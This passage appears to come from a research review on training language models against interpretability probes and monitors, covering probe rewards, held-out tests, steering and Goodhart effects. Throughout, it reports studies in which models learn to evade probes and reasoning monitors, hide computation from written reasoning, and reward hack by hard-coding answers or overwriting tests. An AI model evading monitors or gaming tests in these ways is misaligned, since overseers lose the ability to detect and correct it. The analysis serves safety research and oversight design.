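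This is good evidence that evading the probe was not the easiest thing to learn. It is weaker evidence that the probe is safe to optimize, because the model broke down before training applied the pressure that might have made the probe fail. The breakdown is also a failure of the reward. The reward penalized illegible responses, so either the legibility judge missed the incoherence or it appeared in text that wasn't scored. A developer would at least notice a model that writes nonsense, whereas critics worry about failures that could be mistaken for success.

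### Intentional design

Goodfire presents the study as a first demonstration of a larger programme. Its essay on intentional design compares guess-and-check training to an open-loop control system, which acts without observing its effects as it goes. Interpretability could close the loop by showing developers how each example would change the model, so that they can allow some of those changes and block others.

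The essay illustrates this with a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Researchers can split the weight update into the sparse autoencoder features it would strengthen, which include both "arithmetic" and "pirate speech". Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate component from every update fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it.

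Goodfire draws from such failures a principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes how each weight should change during training). If the training objective rewards something, blocking one route to it only leads the model to find another, so Goodfire recommends changing what the objective rewards. Penalizing a model by sending gradients through a probe violates this principle, because the quickest way to lower the penalty is to move the activations. A reward from a frozen reader is consistent with it, in Goodfire's view, because the ordinary training process then favours better answers. The hallucination study fits this account but did not compare the two designs directly. The principle also does not predict which behaviour a model will learn most easily. A probe reward failed in at least one study of arithmetic.

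To address the worry that training spoils the test set, the essay suggests using different tools for training and for the final test. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. The final test happens only once, so it can use tools that take much more, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical.

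Goodfire's leaders are more cautious about using these methods now than the essay's ambitions might suggest, and their position is close to that of their critics. In the March interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said developers should not use the methods in a frontier training run until they can show that people find hidden flaws in the trained model at least as well as before. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, advised against using them to make a model less deceptive and conceded that deception might never be a suitable target. Hallucinations are a better first target because researchers can measure them carefully and the stakes are low.

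In The Cognitive Revolution's August 2026 interview *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam said that in later experiments, training sometimes led a model to evade the probe and sometimes did not. By then, Goodfire had made related methods work on models with up to a trillion parameters. Balsam speculated that they might keep working under DPO but fail in very long reinforcement learning. He still rejected a general prohibition, because he sees no way to align AI systems without shaping what they learn in training.

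Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Silico to individual researchers for $1,000 a month, and its larger contracts start in the seven figures. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* calls Silico a platform for "intentional model design", and the company's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, advertises the 58% result. McGrath has also said that the company holds back some of its research, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can abandon a method that turns out to be dangerous. Published successes may therefore give an incomplete picture.

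Goodfire also has a commercial incentive to keep models monitorable. It sells monitors, and Balsam noted that destroying a model's monitorability would destroy part of what the company offers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect cheating as it happens, which would lose their value if training taught models to evade them. But a company that trains frontier models might weigh these risks differently, and in November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

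## The case for training on some signals and holding others back

Developers can accept the critics' point about losing the test set and still train on some internal signals, as long as they keep an independent way to check the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, took this position in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). Like Nanda, he sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on everything else, because good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. His firm requirement is that developers keep a held-out test and that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either".

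A literature review posted on LessWrong in July 2026 treats this requirement as the real red line. It rules out no proxy in advance, but says developers should know how closely the proxy they train on is related to the ones they keep for evaluation. The review also argues that some ways of training on a probe push a model much harder to fool the probe than others do, a claim that has a short mathematical basis.

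### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a developer wants a model to earn a task reward R without triggering a deception probe. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and let s(y) be the probe's score when it reads the policy's own activations on that response. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer wants to maximize

J = Σ π(y)·[R(y) − λ·s(y)]

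where the sum runs over all possible responses. The policy's weights enter this sum in two places. They determine how probable each response is, and they also determine the activations behind it, so s(y) can change while the text of y stays the same. The product rule, together with the identity ∇π = π·∇log π, gives

∇J = average of {[R(y) − λ·s(y)]·∇log π(y)} − λ·average of {∇s(y)}

with both averages taken over responses sampled from the policy. The part with ∇log π, the response term, makes well-paid responses more probable and badly paid ones less so. The part with ∇s, the activation term, lowers the score of a response without needing to change a word of it. For a linear probe, s = w·h + b, it pushes the activation h in the direction opposite to w.

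*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by Taufeeque and colleagues from the safety organization FAR, explains that policy-gradient training computes only the response term, because the probe's score enters the update as a plain number. Intuitively, training can't choose between different activations for the same response within a batch of rollouts, because the same weights reading the same text produce the same activations. According to the LessWrong review, the result applies to every reinforcement learning method widely used for language models, though not to every possible one.

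Training puts direct pressure on the model's activations when gradients flow through the probe into them, and indirect pressure when the probe's score is used only to make sampled responses more or less likely.

A toy policy with two adjustable numbers, a and c, shows how much this can matter. The policy lies with probability sigmoid(a), which starts at 50%. Raising c lowers the probe's score on lies without changing any text. A lie gets a task reward of 1 and a probe score of 0.9 − c, while an honest answer gets 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 1 and c = 0, the total reward is 0.1 for a lie and 0.4 for an honest answer. Policy-gradient training makes lies steadily rarer and leaves c unchanged, because c has no effect on the text. The full gradient also raises c. If both numbers change with the same step size, c passes 0.3 while the policy still lies about 49% of the time. After that, a lie gets more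 total reward than an honest answer, so training makes lying more common.

Fine-tuning with the probe in the loss has the same problem. For a training response y*, the loss is

loss = −log π(y*) + λ·s(y*)

and gradient descent differentiates both parts. Because y* is fixed, the probe can't favour a different response, and the only way to reduce its part of the loss is to change the activations behind this one. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, williawa explains why this is easy. A behaviour such as reward hacking probably involves circuits all over the model, but the probe reads a single direction, and rotating one representation a little takes much less training than rebuilding the circuits.

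Using a probe to filter responses or rank pairs for DPO puts only indirect pressure on the activations, since the probe just chooses the data. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the activation term is exactly zero because the policy's weights don't affect the copy's activations. If the probe reads the policy itself, the activation term still exists, but training doesn't use it. This difference matters if the policy's activations change for some other reason.

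### What indirect pressure can still do

The derivation does not show that a probe is safe to use as a reward. The response term can favour honest text, but it can also favour dishonest text that scores well. Models have learned to evade monitors of written reasoning, even though developers don't send gradients through those monitors either.

The activations can also move as a side effect. Real networks have no separate number like c. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so an update meant to change one also changes the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found such drift even in ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward. If the drift lowers the probe's score on lies, a probe that reads the policy's activations will penalize lies too little, and the response term will then make them more common.

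How quickly the probe's errors come to dominate training depends on what makes its scores differ between rollouts. williawa argues that if 99% of the variation in a probe's score comes from real cheating and 1% from the probe's mistakes, and the two are equally easy to learn, training changes the cheating 99 times as fast as the mistakes. But these proportions change as training reduces cheating. If a share p of rollouts cheat, and an ideal probe would score them 1 and the rest 0, cheating contributes a variance of p(1 − p). The table holds the variance from the probe's mistakes at 0.0025 for illustration.

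| Rollouts that cheat | Variance from cheating | Variance from mistakes | Share of the pressure that goes to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.0025 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0025 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0025 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 71% |

The total pressure in the last row is about 70 times weaker than in the first, so the harm builds up slowly. But most of the benefit comes early, which is a reason to stop once cheating has become rare.

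It may be easier for training to stop the model cheating than to make it fool the probe, or the reverse. Nanda expects gradient descent to make whichever change is easier. If fooling the probe is the only way to do well on the task, the probe has to be very robust. If good behaviour would also do well, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn, which is a much easier requirement to meet. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, tested a related idea on written reasoning. Before training, they classified each reward on the reasoning as aligned with the reward on the output, unrelated to it or in conflict with it. Training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

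The post *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to …* proposes a stricter test for training on probes. Developers should first have a coherent explanation of why the features the probes read are much more robust to optimization than the misbehaviour they want to detect. The post says that almost nobody is likely to have one.

### Designs in order of exposure

williawa ranks four designs from the least to the most favourable, and the two-term gradient explains most of the order.

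| Design | Direct pressure on the activations? | Can drift in the policy's activations distort the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients flow through the probe | Yes | Yes |
| Score used as a reward, read from the policy | No | Yes |
| Score used as a reward, read from a frozen copy | No | No |
| Reward computed from "beliefs" that it cannot update | No | Yes, but the reward does not drive the drift |

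The last row is Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires. williawa thinks it would be hard to build with language models, or with anything else that developers pretrain and then fine-tune. The frozen copy is therefore the best of the four for current models. Its main remaining weakness is text that misleads it.

Nanda also worries about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so during training. Retraining would make the reward more effective, because the probe could follow a representation that moves. But in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* Nanda warns that it also optimizes against "the property of being probeable". With a fixed probe, the representation only has to move away from one direction, and a fresh probe may still work afterwards. A commenter suggested that the second round of retraining need not be riskier than the first, because if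 a new linear probe could still find the representation after one move, the next move may well be of the same kind. Nanda replied that repeated rounds would eventually make the concept unreadable.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that indirect pressure is safer. They argued that gradients through one probe will most likely spoil only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model a way of thinking that avoids many probes, including those the developer held back. The reply was that nobody knows yet how easily either method breaks a probe. The objection is worth testing, because the ranking above is based on how exposed the training probe is, while the rule about held-out tests depends on how much training damages the other probes.

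### Whether two measures fail together

Suppose a training probe and a reserve probe each miss 10% of lies, and training eliminates every lie that the training probe catches. If the misses are unrelated, the reserve probe still catches 90% of the lies that remain. If both probes miss the same lies, it catches none. Between these extremes, for two probes with the same miss rate m,

share of remaining lies that the reserve probe misses = m + φ·(1 − m)

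where φ is the correlation between the two sets of misses. A correlation of 0.3 raises the reserve probe's miss rate from 10% to 37%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 55%. So a reserve measure can lose much of its value without any change in the model's representations, simply because training has removed the easy cases.

A developer can estimate φ before training from a set of known lies. Out of 1,000 lies, two uncorrelated probes would both miss about 10, while two probes with a φ of 0.3 would both miss about 37. The hard part is finding lies that resemble the ones the model will tell after training.

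The LessWrong review points out that measures can also be related by deteriorating together when a developer optimizes one of them. Tests on the original model can't reveal this, so someone has to train against one measure and check the others. One proposal in the comments on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is to take a benchmark for methods of detecting misalignment, train against a single method, and record how much the bad behaviour declines and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what is left. The results might not carry over to a different model or a longer run, but they would provide measurements of independence instead of guesses.

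Independent measures would be very valuable. In MacDermott's pessimistic example, aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a detector, so passing it raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott added that several independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. Passing each independent detector of this quality doubles the odds of alignment, so a model that passes seven has about a 56% chance of being aligned. If the seven detectors always agree, a model that passes them all still has only about a 2% chance, because the other six add no information to the first.

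### What to hold back, and for how long

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* treats this as an allocation problem. Some proxies are more useful in training and others when held back, and the proxies a developer holds back determine how well the developer can measure alignment after training.

People who accept this still disagree about which measures to hold back. Kokotajlo considers written reasoning the best candidate. The review also argues that probes make better training signals than monitors of written reasoning do. A developer can fit new probes on other data, at other layers or after training has finished, whereas all monitors of written reasoning read the same text. If training removes a computation from that text, none of them will detect it. People can also read written reasoning without the tools they need to read activations. Amodei and Schoen would instead hold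 back measures of the model's internals.

Which signals to hold back probably depends on the fault. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that many dangerous plans seem to need long chains of reasoning, which current models can hardly carry out without writing them down. Written reasoning is therefore a strong signal to hold back for detecting such plans. It is weaker for detecting a short false statement, which may need no written reasoning.

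Developers could avoid the choice by training on many different measures at once. In an Anthropic experiment that the same post describes, a model learned to get past a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning when trained against either one alone, but made no progress against both together. A critic in the comments replied that developers need a held-out measure to find out whether such training produced good behaviour or better-hidden bad behaviour. The experiment's designers could tell because they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, but a developer with an ordinary model would not know this.

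People also disagree about when to train on internals. A commenter on williawa's post, crediting the point to Herbie Bradley, observed that every held-out measure eventually stops being informative, because models pick up general tricks that satisfy it as developers respond to its results. At that point, the commenter argued, developers may as well train on it, which suggests training on internals late. williawa would rather do it early, while the model is less able to work against the probe, and hopes that good motives will persist. In *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, Lee objects to training early and would instead train on the signal once, with no capability training during or after it, to stop bad behaviour from evolving around the probe. Lee notes that companies already get the order wrong when they train a model to be helpful and harmless before training it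 for capability.

A developer can also learn from a signal without including it in the reward. Another commenter on the same post suggests monitoring a probe for reward hacking during a run. When its readings rise, the developer stops the run, finds the tasks responsible, fixes the flaws that made cheating possible, and restarts from a point before the cheating began. A model could still learn to cheat undetected, but the reward would not have specifically favoured cheating that the probe misses. Like guess-and-check, this method gradually makes the probe somewhat less independent of training.

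### Using up the reserve

The rule protects developers only if they stop before they have trained on every good measure, and the record so far is not encouraging. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces an exchange in which Schoen observes that Anthropic at first optimized its models' written reasoning. OpenAI published evidence that this can lead to concealment, but still trains on written reasoning in deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning about safety rules. The post's author thinks this method is probably harmless. A commenter was more worried that companies train on reasoning to fix everyday product faults, and could thereby lose the evidence they would need if a model were really scheming.

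Each such decision can look sensible in isolation because the product improves at once, while the harm appears only if a later model hides something that the lost measure would have shown. The post's author, who favours reserves, suggested in the same comments that it might be worth accepting evaluation measures more closely related to the training ones if this allowed developers to remove much more bad behaviour. Under the formula for correlated misses, with 10% miss rates, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the share of remaining lies that the reserve probe catches from 63% to 45%.

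Nanda doubts that frontier companies will soon use model internals in training, because changing their highly tuned training systems would be a lot of trouble. A commenter replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and that retraining the probe regularly would not be much harder. Nanda conceded that the simple version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to bother only for a significant gain.

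## The case for editing or steering the concept instead of rewarding it

A developer who has found a concept direction can move the model along it by editing weights or steering activations, instead of using it as a reward. This keeps the probe's score out of training. If the score were a reward, the policy could drift over thousands of updates toward whatever the probe misses. A single edit avoids this because it gives the model no repeated feedback from which to learn the probe's errors.

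Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* to stop a model from cheating at programming tasks. They share the critics' worry about training against safety monitors, so they use their probe only while the finished model runs.

### How much feedback each use provides

Steering replaces an activation h with h' = h + αv. Making the same shift at every token is equivalent to adding αv to the constant term in a layer's output, so a developer can make it permanent with one change to the weights. Another edit removes the concept:

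h' = h − (v·h)v

where v has length 1. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit gives h' = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero.

The table orders five uses of an internal signal by how much the weights can learn from it.

| Use | What the signal determines | What reaches the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One-time weight edit | A direction and a strength, which the developer sets once | One change, with no later feedback |
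| Steering | The same, at every token the model processes | Nothing |
| Best of n samples | Which of n responses the user sees | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning | How much more or less likely each sampled response becomes | One number per response, over many updates |
| Fine-tuning through the representation | Which way each activation should move | One number per entry of each activation, over many updates |

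The methods in the last two rows provide very different amounts of feedback. In reinforcement learning, a 500-token response returns a single number. If gradients instead flow through a probe that reads a 4,000-entry activation at every token, the same response returns 2 million numbers, each specifying how to change one entry to lower the score. Reinforcement learning makes up for its coarser feedback by scoring many responses, nearly 12 million in Goodfire's hallucination run.

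### The limit on best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection has a known limit on how far it can move a model's responses. Rank all the responses the model might give to a prompt by their score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A response at position u beats n − 1 others with probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

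KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u among winners)

That last average is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The result is exact if scores never tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For n = 256 it is 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats. Sixteen times as much sampling therefore adds less than 3 nats. Selection also can't make any response more than n times as likely as before.

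Selection can still favour a response because the probe scores it too highly, as in the earlier example with 1,000 samples. But every candidate comes from the original model, and the probe reads the activations of that unchanged model.

This protection disappears if the developer trains the model on the selected responses and repeats the process. Taking the best of 16 responses that are each already the best of 16 is the same as taking the best of 256. After two rounds with the same score, a model that imitated its best-of-16 responses perfectly would be about 4.5 nats from where it started. After ten rounds, it would match the best of 16^10 samples, about a trillion, at a distance of nearly 27 nats. No developer could sample that many responses directly, but ten rounds of training are easy to run. Similarly, one edit gives the model very little chance to exploit a probe's errors, but a long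 series of edits, each chosen by the same score, could exploit them as thoroughly as a reward does.

### Steering a finished model

Meek and colleagues tested the simplest version of the idea, in which the weights stay fixed. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Without intervention, it cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted ones.

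The researchers built one direction from the difference between passages where the model decided to cheat and passages where it declined to. They optimized another so that adding it made honest continuations more likely and cheating ones less likely. The optimized direction worked best. Adding it to the activations reduced cheating to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

Adding a vector changes every token, including those that have nothing to do with cheating. Meek and colleagues therefore also tried a cap. If p = v·h is the component along the cheating direction and τ is a threshold, the cap is

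h' = h − max(0, p − τ)·v

With τ = 2, capping moves an activation with p = 5 back to p = 2 and leaves one with p = 1 unchanged. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability.

The researchers measured what the model submitted, so this is good evidence that steering can change behaviour and not just a probe's reading. It is weaker evidence that steering is better than other methods, because putting written principles against cheating in the prompt reduced the rate to 2%, which is about as well as most of the steering did on these problems. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose their effect in very long sessions, which is plausible.

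### Overshooting and searching

Steering has its own version of the extremal Goodhart effect. Adding αv to a model's activations changes a linear probe's score by α(w·v), where v is the steering vector and w is the probe's weight vector. If w·v is positive, a larger α always gives a higher score, even when the resulting activations look little like the ones researchers used to fit v. A developer therefore can't use the score to decide when to stop increasing α.

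Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered three models away from flattery and hallucination. At the highest steering strength they used, coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama-3.1-8B away from hallucination, which reduced it to 40%.

The range of useful steering strengths may also shrink as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Google's Gemma 3 models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Small models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The post also notes that at least one model, Llama 3.3 70B, can recover from steering partway through a response, so a model may counteract an edit even when its weights are fixed.

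This was an informal test of one simple method, and its author suspects that well-known facts are unusually hard to override. Meek and colleagues did not have this problem with a 27-billion-parameter model, perhaps because they were strengthening the model's existing tendency to behave honestly.

Choosing an edit also involves searching over possible settings. Meek and colleagues fitted directions at 16 layers and compared several ways of finding and applying them, and Tang and colleagues tried 13 strengths. A developer who combined 16 layers, 13 strengths and three directions would have 624 settings to choose from. If all of them were equally good and their measured results differed only by independent chance, the top-scoring setting would still look about three standard deviations better than it was. Real settings resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it is the same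 regressional effect that makes the top-scoring answer look too honest.

The usual remedy is to test the chosen setting on fresh examples. When Meek and colleagues applied their vectors to 400 tasks in ordinary language, the old thresholds no longer suited the activations, so they chose new ones using 91 tasks and tested on the other 309. This protects against picking a setting that did well by chance, but not against a mistake in the measure itself, since the same AI judge labelled the cheating in both sets.

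Further training may also require another search. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases that controlled an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length. A developer who updates a model regularly would have to keep refitting the edits, which adds a round of feedback each time.

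Meek and colleagues also found their most effective vector by search, using gradient descent. The direction they built from averages promoted words like "trick" and "disguised", while the optimized vectors promoted mostly unrelated fragments. The most effective edit was therefore also one of the hardest to interpret, and a developer would have to judge it by its results.

### Preventative steering

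Developers can also steer a model while they fine-tune it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering for training data that would teach a model a bad trait as well as something useful. Their persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when prompted to display the trait and when prompted to do the opposite. They add a fixed multiple of this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Surprisingly, this steers the model toward the bad trait during training. The usual explanation, which Lambert also gives, is that the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it.

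Suppose, as a simple example, that fitting the data requires a component of 5 along the "evil" direction, and that the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own component to 5. If the added vector supplies 5, the model's own component can stay at 0. If the vector supplies 7, training lowers the model's own component to −2, and when the developer removes the vector, the model is less evil than it was before training.

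*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire and the MATS research programme, reports this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on malicious advice. The gradient pushed activations toward "evil" without the vector and away from "evil" with it. After training, a judge scored the model trained without the vector at 91.7 for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering at strength 2 reduced the score to 33.3, and strength 9 reduced it to 2.8. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector had almost no effect.

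This explanation is incomplete. Adding the vector at strength 2 made the training data harder to predict, yet the defence worked. If the vector simply accounted for the evil content, the data should have become easier to predict. Grant and colleagues also tried deleting the evil component from the gradient at every layer, with no steering. The model became about as evil as it did without the deletion, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Goodfire's attempt to delete "pirate speech" from every update failed in the same way.

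Forcing the gradient to push against the evil direction did work, and kept the score at 0.5. But when the researchers continued this for more than one pass through the data, the activations moved far along the axis and the model became incoherent. A moderate fixed vector avoids this because its effect weakens as the model adjusts. In the example above, training stops lowering the component once it reaches −2. Like an uncapped reward, a rule that always pushes the same way has no such stopping point.

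Preventative steering can preserve useful learning better than steering after training. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned a model on 1,000 recent facts, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level, but steering the finished model reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%.

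The method can also interfere with learning unrelated traits. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters, to see whether it could still learn the capitals. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without the vector and 50.8% with the vector at strength 2. The method also works poorly for some traits. On data full of hallucinations, the same strength only lowered the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi may have gotten a better result because their data consisted of true facts, or because they steered every layer instead of one.

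Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering against hallucination also changed how often models complied with harmful requests, a side effect that earlier tests had not examined. On one standard set of attacks, compliance fell from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though most of the hallucination remained. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by no more than 5 points within any set of runs, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the change.

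That change made the models safer, though much of the gain may have come from repairing damage done by the hallucination data, which had weakened refusals. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. Qwen2.5-14B's safety did not change on one benchmark, but on another the share of unsafe requests it fully or partly answered rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the hallucination result is a clear case of a direction affecting a property other than the one it is named for.

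A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training and restores it afterwards. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers find the directions to remove by comparing activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Nanda, who worked on the method, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that it seems to "somewhat work", and expects such techniques to be most useful for influencing how a model generalizes. Influencing generalization requires data the model can fit in more than one way.

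### A concept score in the reward, compared with steering

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026; earlier titled *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*) directly compares the two approaches by using the same concept direction both as part of the reward and as a steering target. Its results are evidence against the simple claim that steering is safer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. The models could also overwrite the tests, although nobody told them to. At first they replaced the tests with new ones that their own code failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly, but earned little because the problems were hard. Finally, they returned to cheating, this time with tests that always passed.

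Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, such as closing a support ticket with or without fixing the problem. In some runs, they removed the positive shortcut component from the activations while the model wrote its responses. In others, they lowered the reward for responses with above-average shortcut scores. They then measured how often each trained model cheated when it could, and how many problems it solved when it couldn't cheat.

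| Method during training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut score subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Reward multiplied by a shortcut discount | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Penalty from an AI judge reading the text | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |

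Wu and Tang explain the weak result for steering by noting that the weights were still changing, so the model could learn a way around the blocked direction. It had a strong incentive to do so because steering left the full reward for cheating in place. This fits Goodfire's principle of "not fighting backprop". The experiment is also limited as evidence about edits, since it didn't test editing a model after training had finished. Meek and colleagues steered a finished model, and cheating nearly disappeared. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that steering is much less reliable when training continues to reward the behaviour that steering suppresses.

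The table also shows that putting the score in the reward was not enough. Subtracting it did only slightly better than steering, and the reason is probably in the formulas. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a response's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group, the two penalties for positive z are

subtraction: r' = r − 2z

discount: r' = r × (1 − 2 × sigmoid(z))

A successful cheat earns r = 3.5. At z = 1, subtraction reduces this to 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails, while the discount turns it into about −1.6. Because the sigmoid of a positive number is always above one half, the discount makes every positive reward negative when the shortcut score is above average. Halving the discount's strength would leave cheating with a positive reward, and when Wu and Tang did this, Phi-4-mini's cheating rate rose from 24.9% to 84.0%.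 Whether cheating was still rewarded seems to have mattered most.

The discount also penalizes honest solutions with above-average shortcut scores, but this did little harm. When Phi-4-mini had no way to cheat, it solved 15.0% of the problems after training with the discount and 15.2% after training without it. The discount also reduced cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

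Cheating was easy to recognize from the code, so the improvement was real and not just a lower probe score. But each run lasted only 200 steps of 256 responses, or about 51,000 responses, less than a hundredth of the number in Goodfire's hallucination run. A model might need longer to learn to cheat without raising its shortcut score. An AI judge that read only the text also came within 7 to 9 percentage points of the best internal method, so when misbehaviour is this visible, a developer might lose little by keeping the internal score out of training.

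### Constraining how the model represents the task

Another way to avoid rewarding a concept score is to limit how training changes the model's representation of its task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) does this with a KL penalty that applies only to the prompt. A language model predicts each next token of a prompt as it reads it. The penalty keeps these predictions close to the original model's but does not constrain the response. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept the rates below 3%, and accuracy was as good or better.

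Two further experiments suggest that much of the relevant change happens in the model's activations on the prompt. Steering prompt activations gave a better combination of low cheating and high accuracy than steering response activations. Transplanting prompt activations from one model to another could transfer cheating or reduce it. Training may therefore teach a model to treat a problem as something to game even before it starts answering.

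A penalty on responses is less selective. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a stronger ordinary KL penalty also suppressed cheating on programming tasks, but it prevented most of the useful learning too, keeping accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

The prompt penalty contains no probe, so training can't exploit a probe's errors. Developers also don't have to know in advance what form the cheating will take. However, the penalty can only preserve what the original model had. Qwen3.5-27B cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems before Meek and colleagues did anything to it, and keeping a model close to that starting point would not remove the cheating.

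## Whether a maximal score still means the concept is present

A developer who rewards a model for its honesty score assumes that a very high score means a very honest answer. The extremal Goodhart effect threatens this assumption, because training can push scores well beyond any in the probe's data. Critics expect the highest-scoring answers to be ones that fool the probe. Defenders expect them to be honest, or doubt that training can reach the answers that fool the probe. Image recognition researchers faced a version of this question first, when they tried to find out what the parts of a trained network respond to.

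### Maximal scores in image models

An image-recognition network consists of many small units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the image that makes this number as large as possible, and called the technique activation maximization. They started from random pixels, calculated how a change in each pixel would affect the unit, moved every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the activation, and repeated this until the gains stopped. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of a real one (treating an image as a vector of pixel values), so that the search could not succeed just by making the values larger. A common alternative is to subtract a penalty, and look for the image x that maximizes

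a(x) − λ·R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a regularizer that is large for unnatural images, such as very noisy ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first results were encouraging. Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits or tiny patches of photographs. For each unit, they tried nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. Many of the patterns looked meaningful.

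Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, got a very different result with networks that classify whole images. They bred images by random mutation, keeping those that a network classified most confidently. Within 50 generations, a digit-recognition network was classifying images that looked nothing like digits as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, was harder to fool with images resembling television static. But when the researchers bred regular patterns instead, its median confidence reached 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

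The patterns shared some features with the classes they were assigned to. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes one class from the others, so an image can score highly with those features and nothing else. A classifier also divides the whole space of possible images into classes, although real photographs fill only a small part of that space, so an image can lie deep inside the starfish region and still be far from any photograph of a starfish.

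A linear probe for honesty classifies half of activation space as honest, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, whether or not any real answer produces activations that far out.

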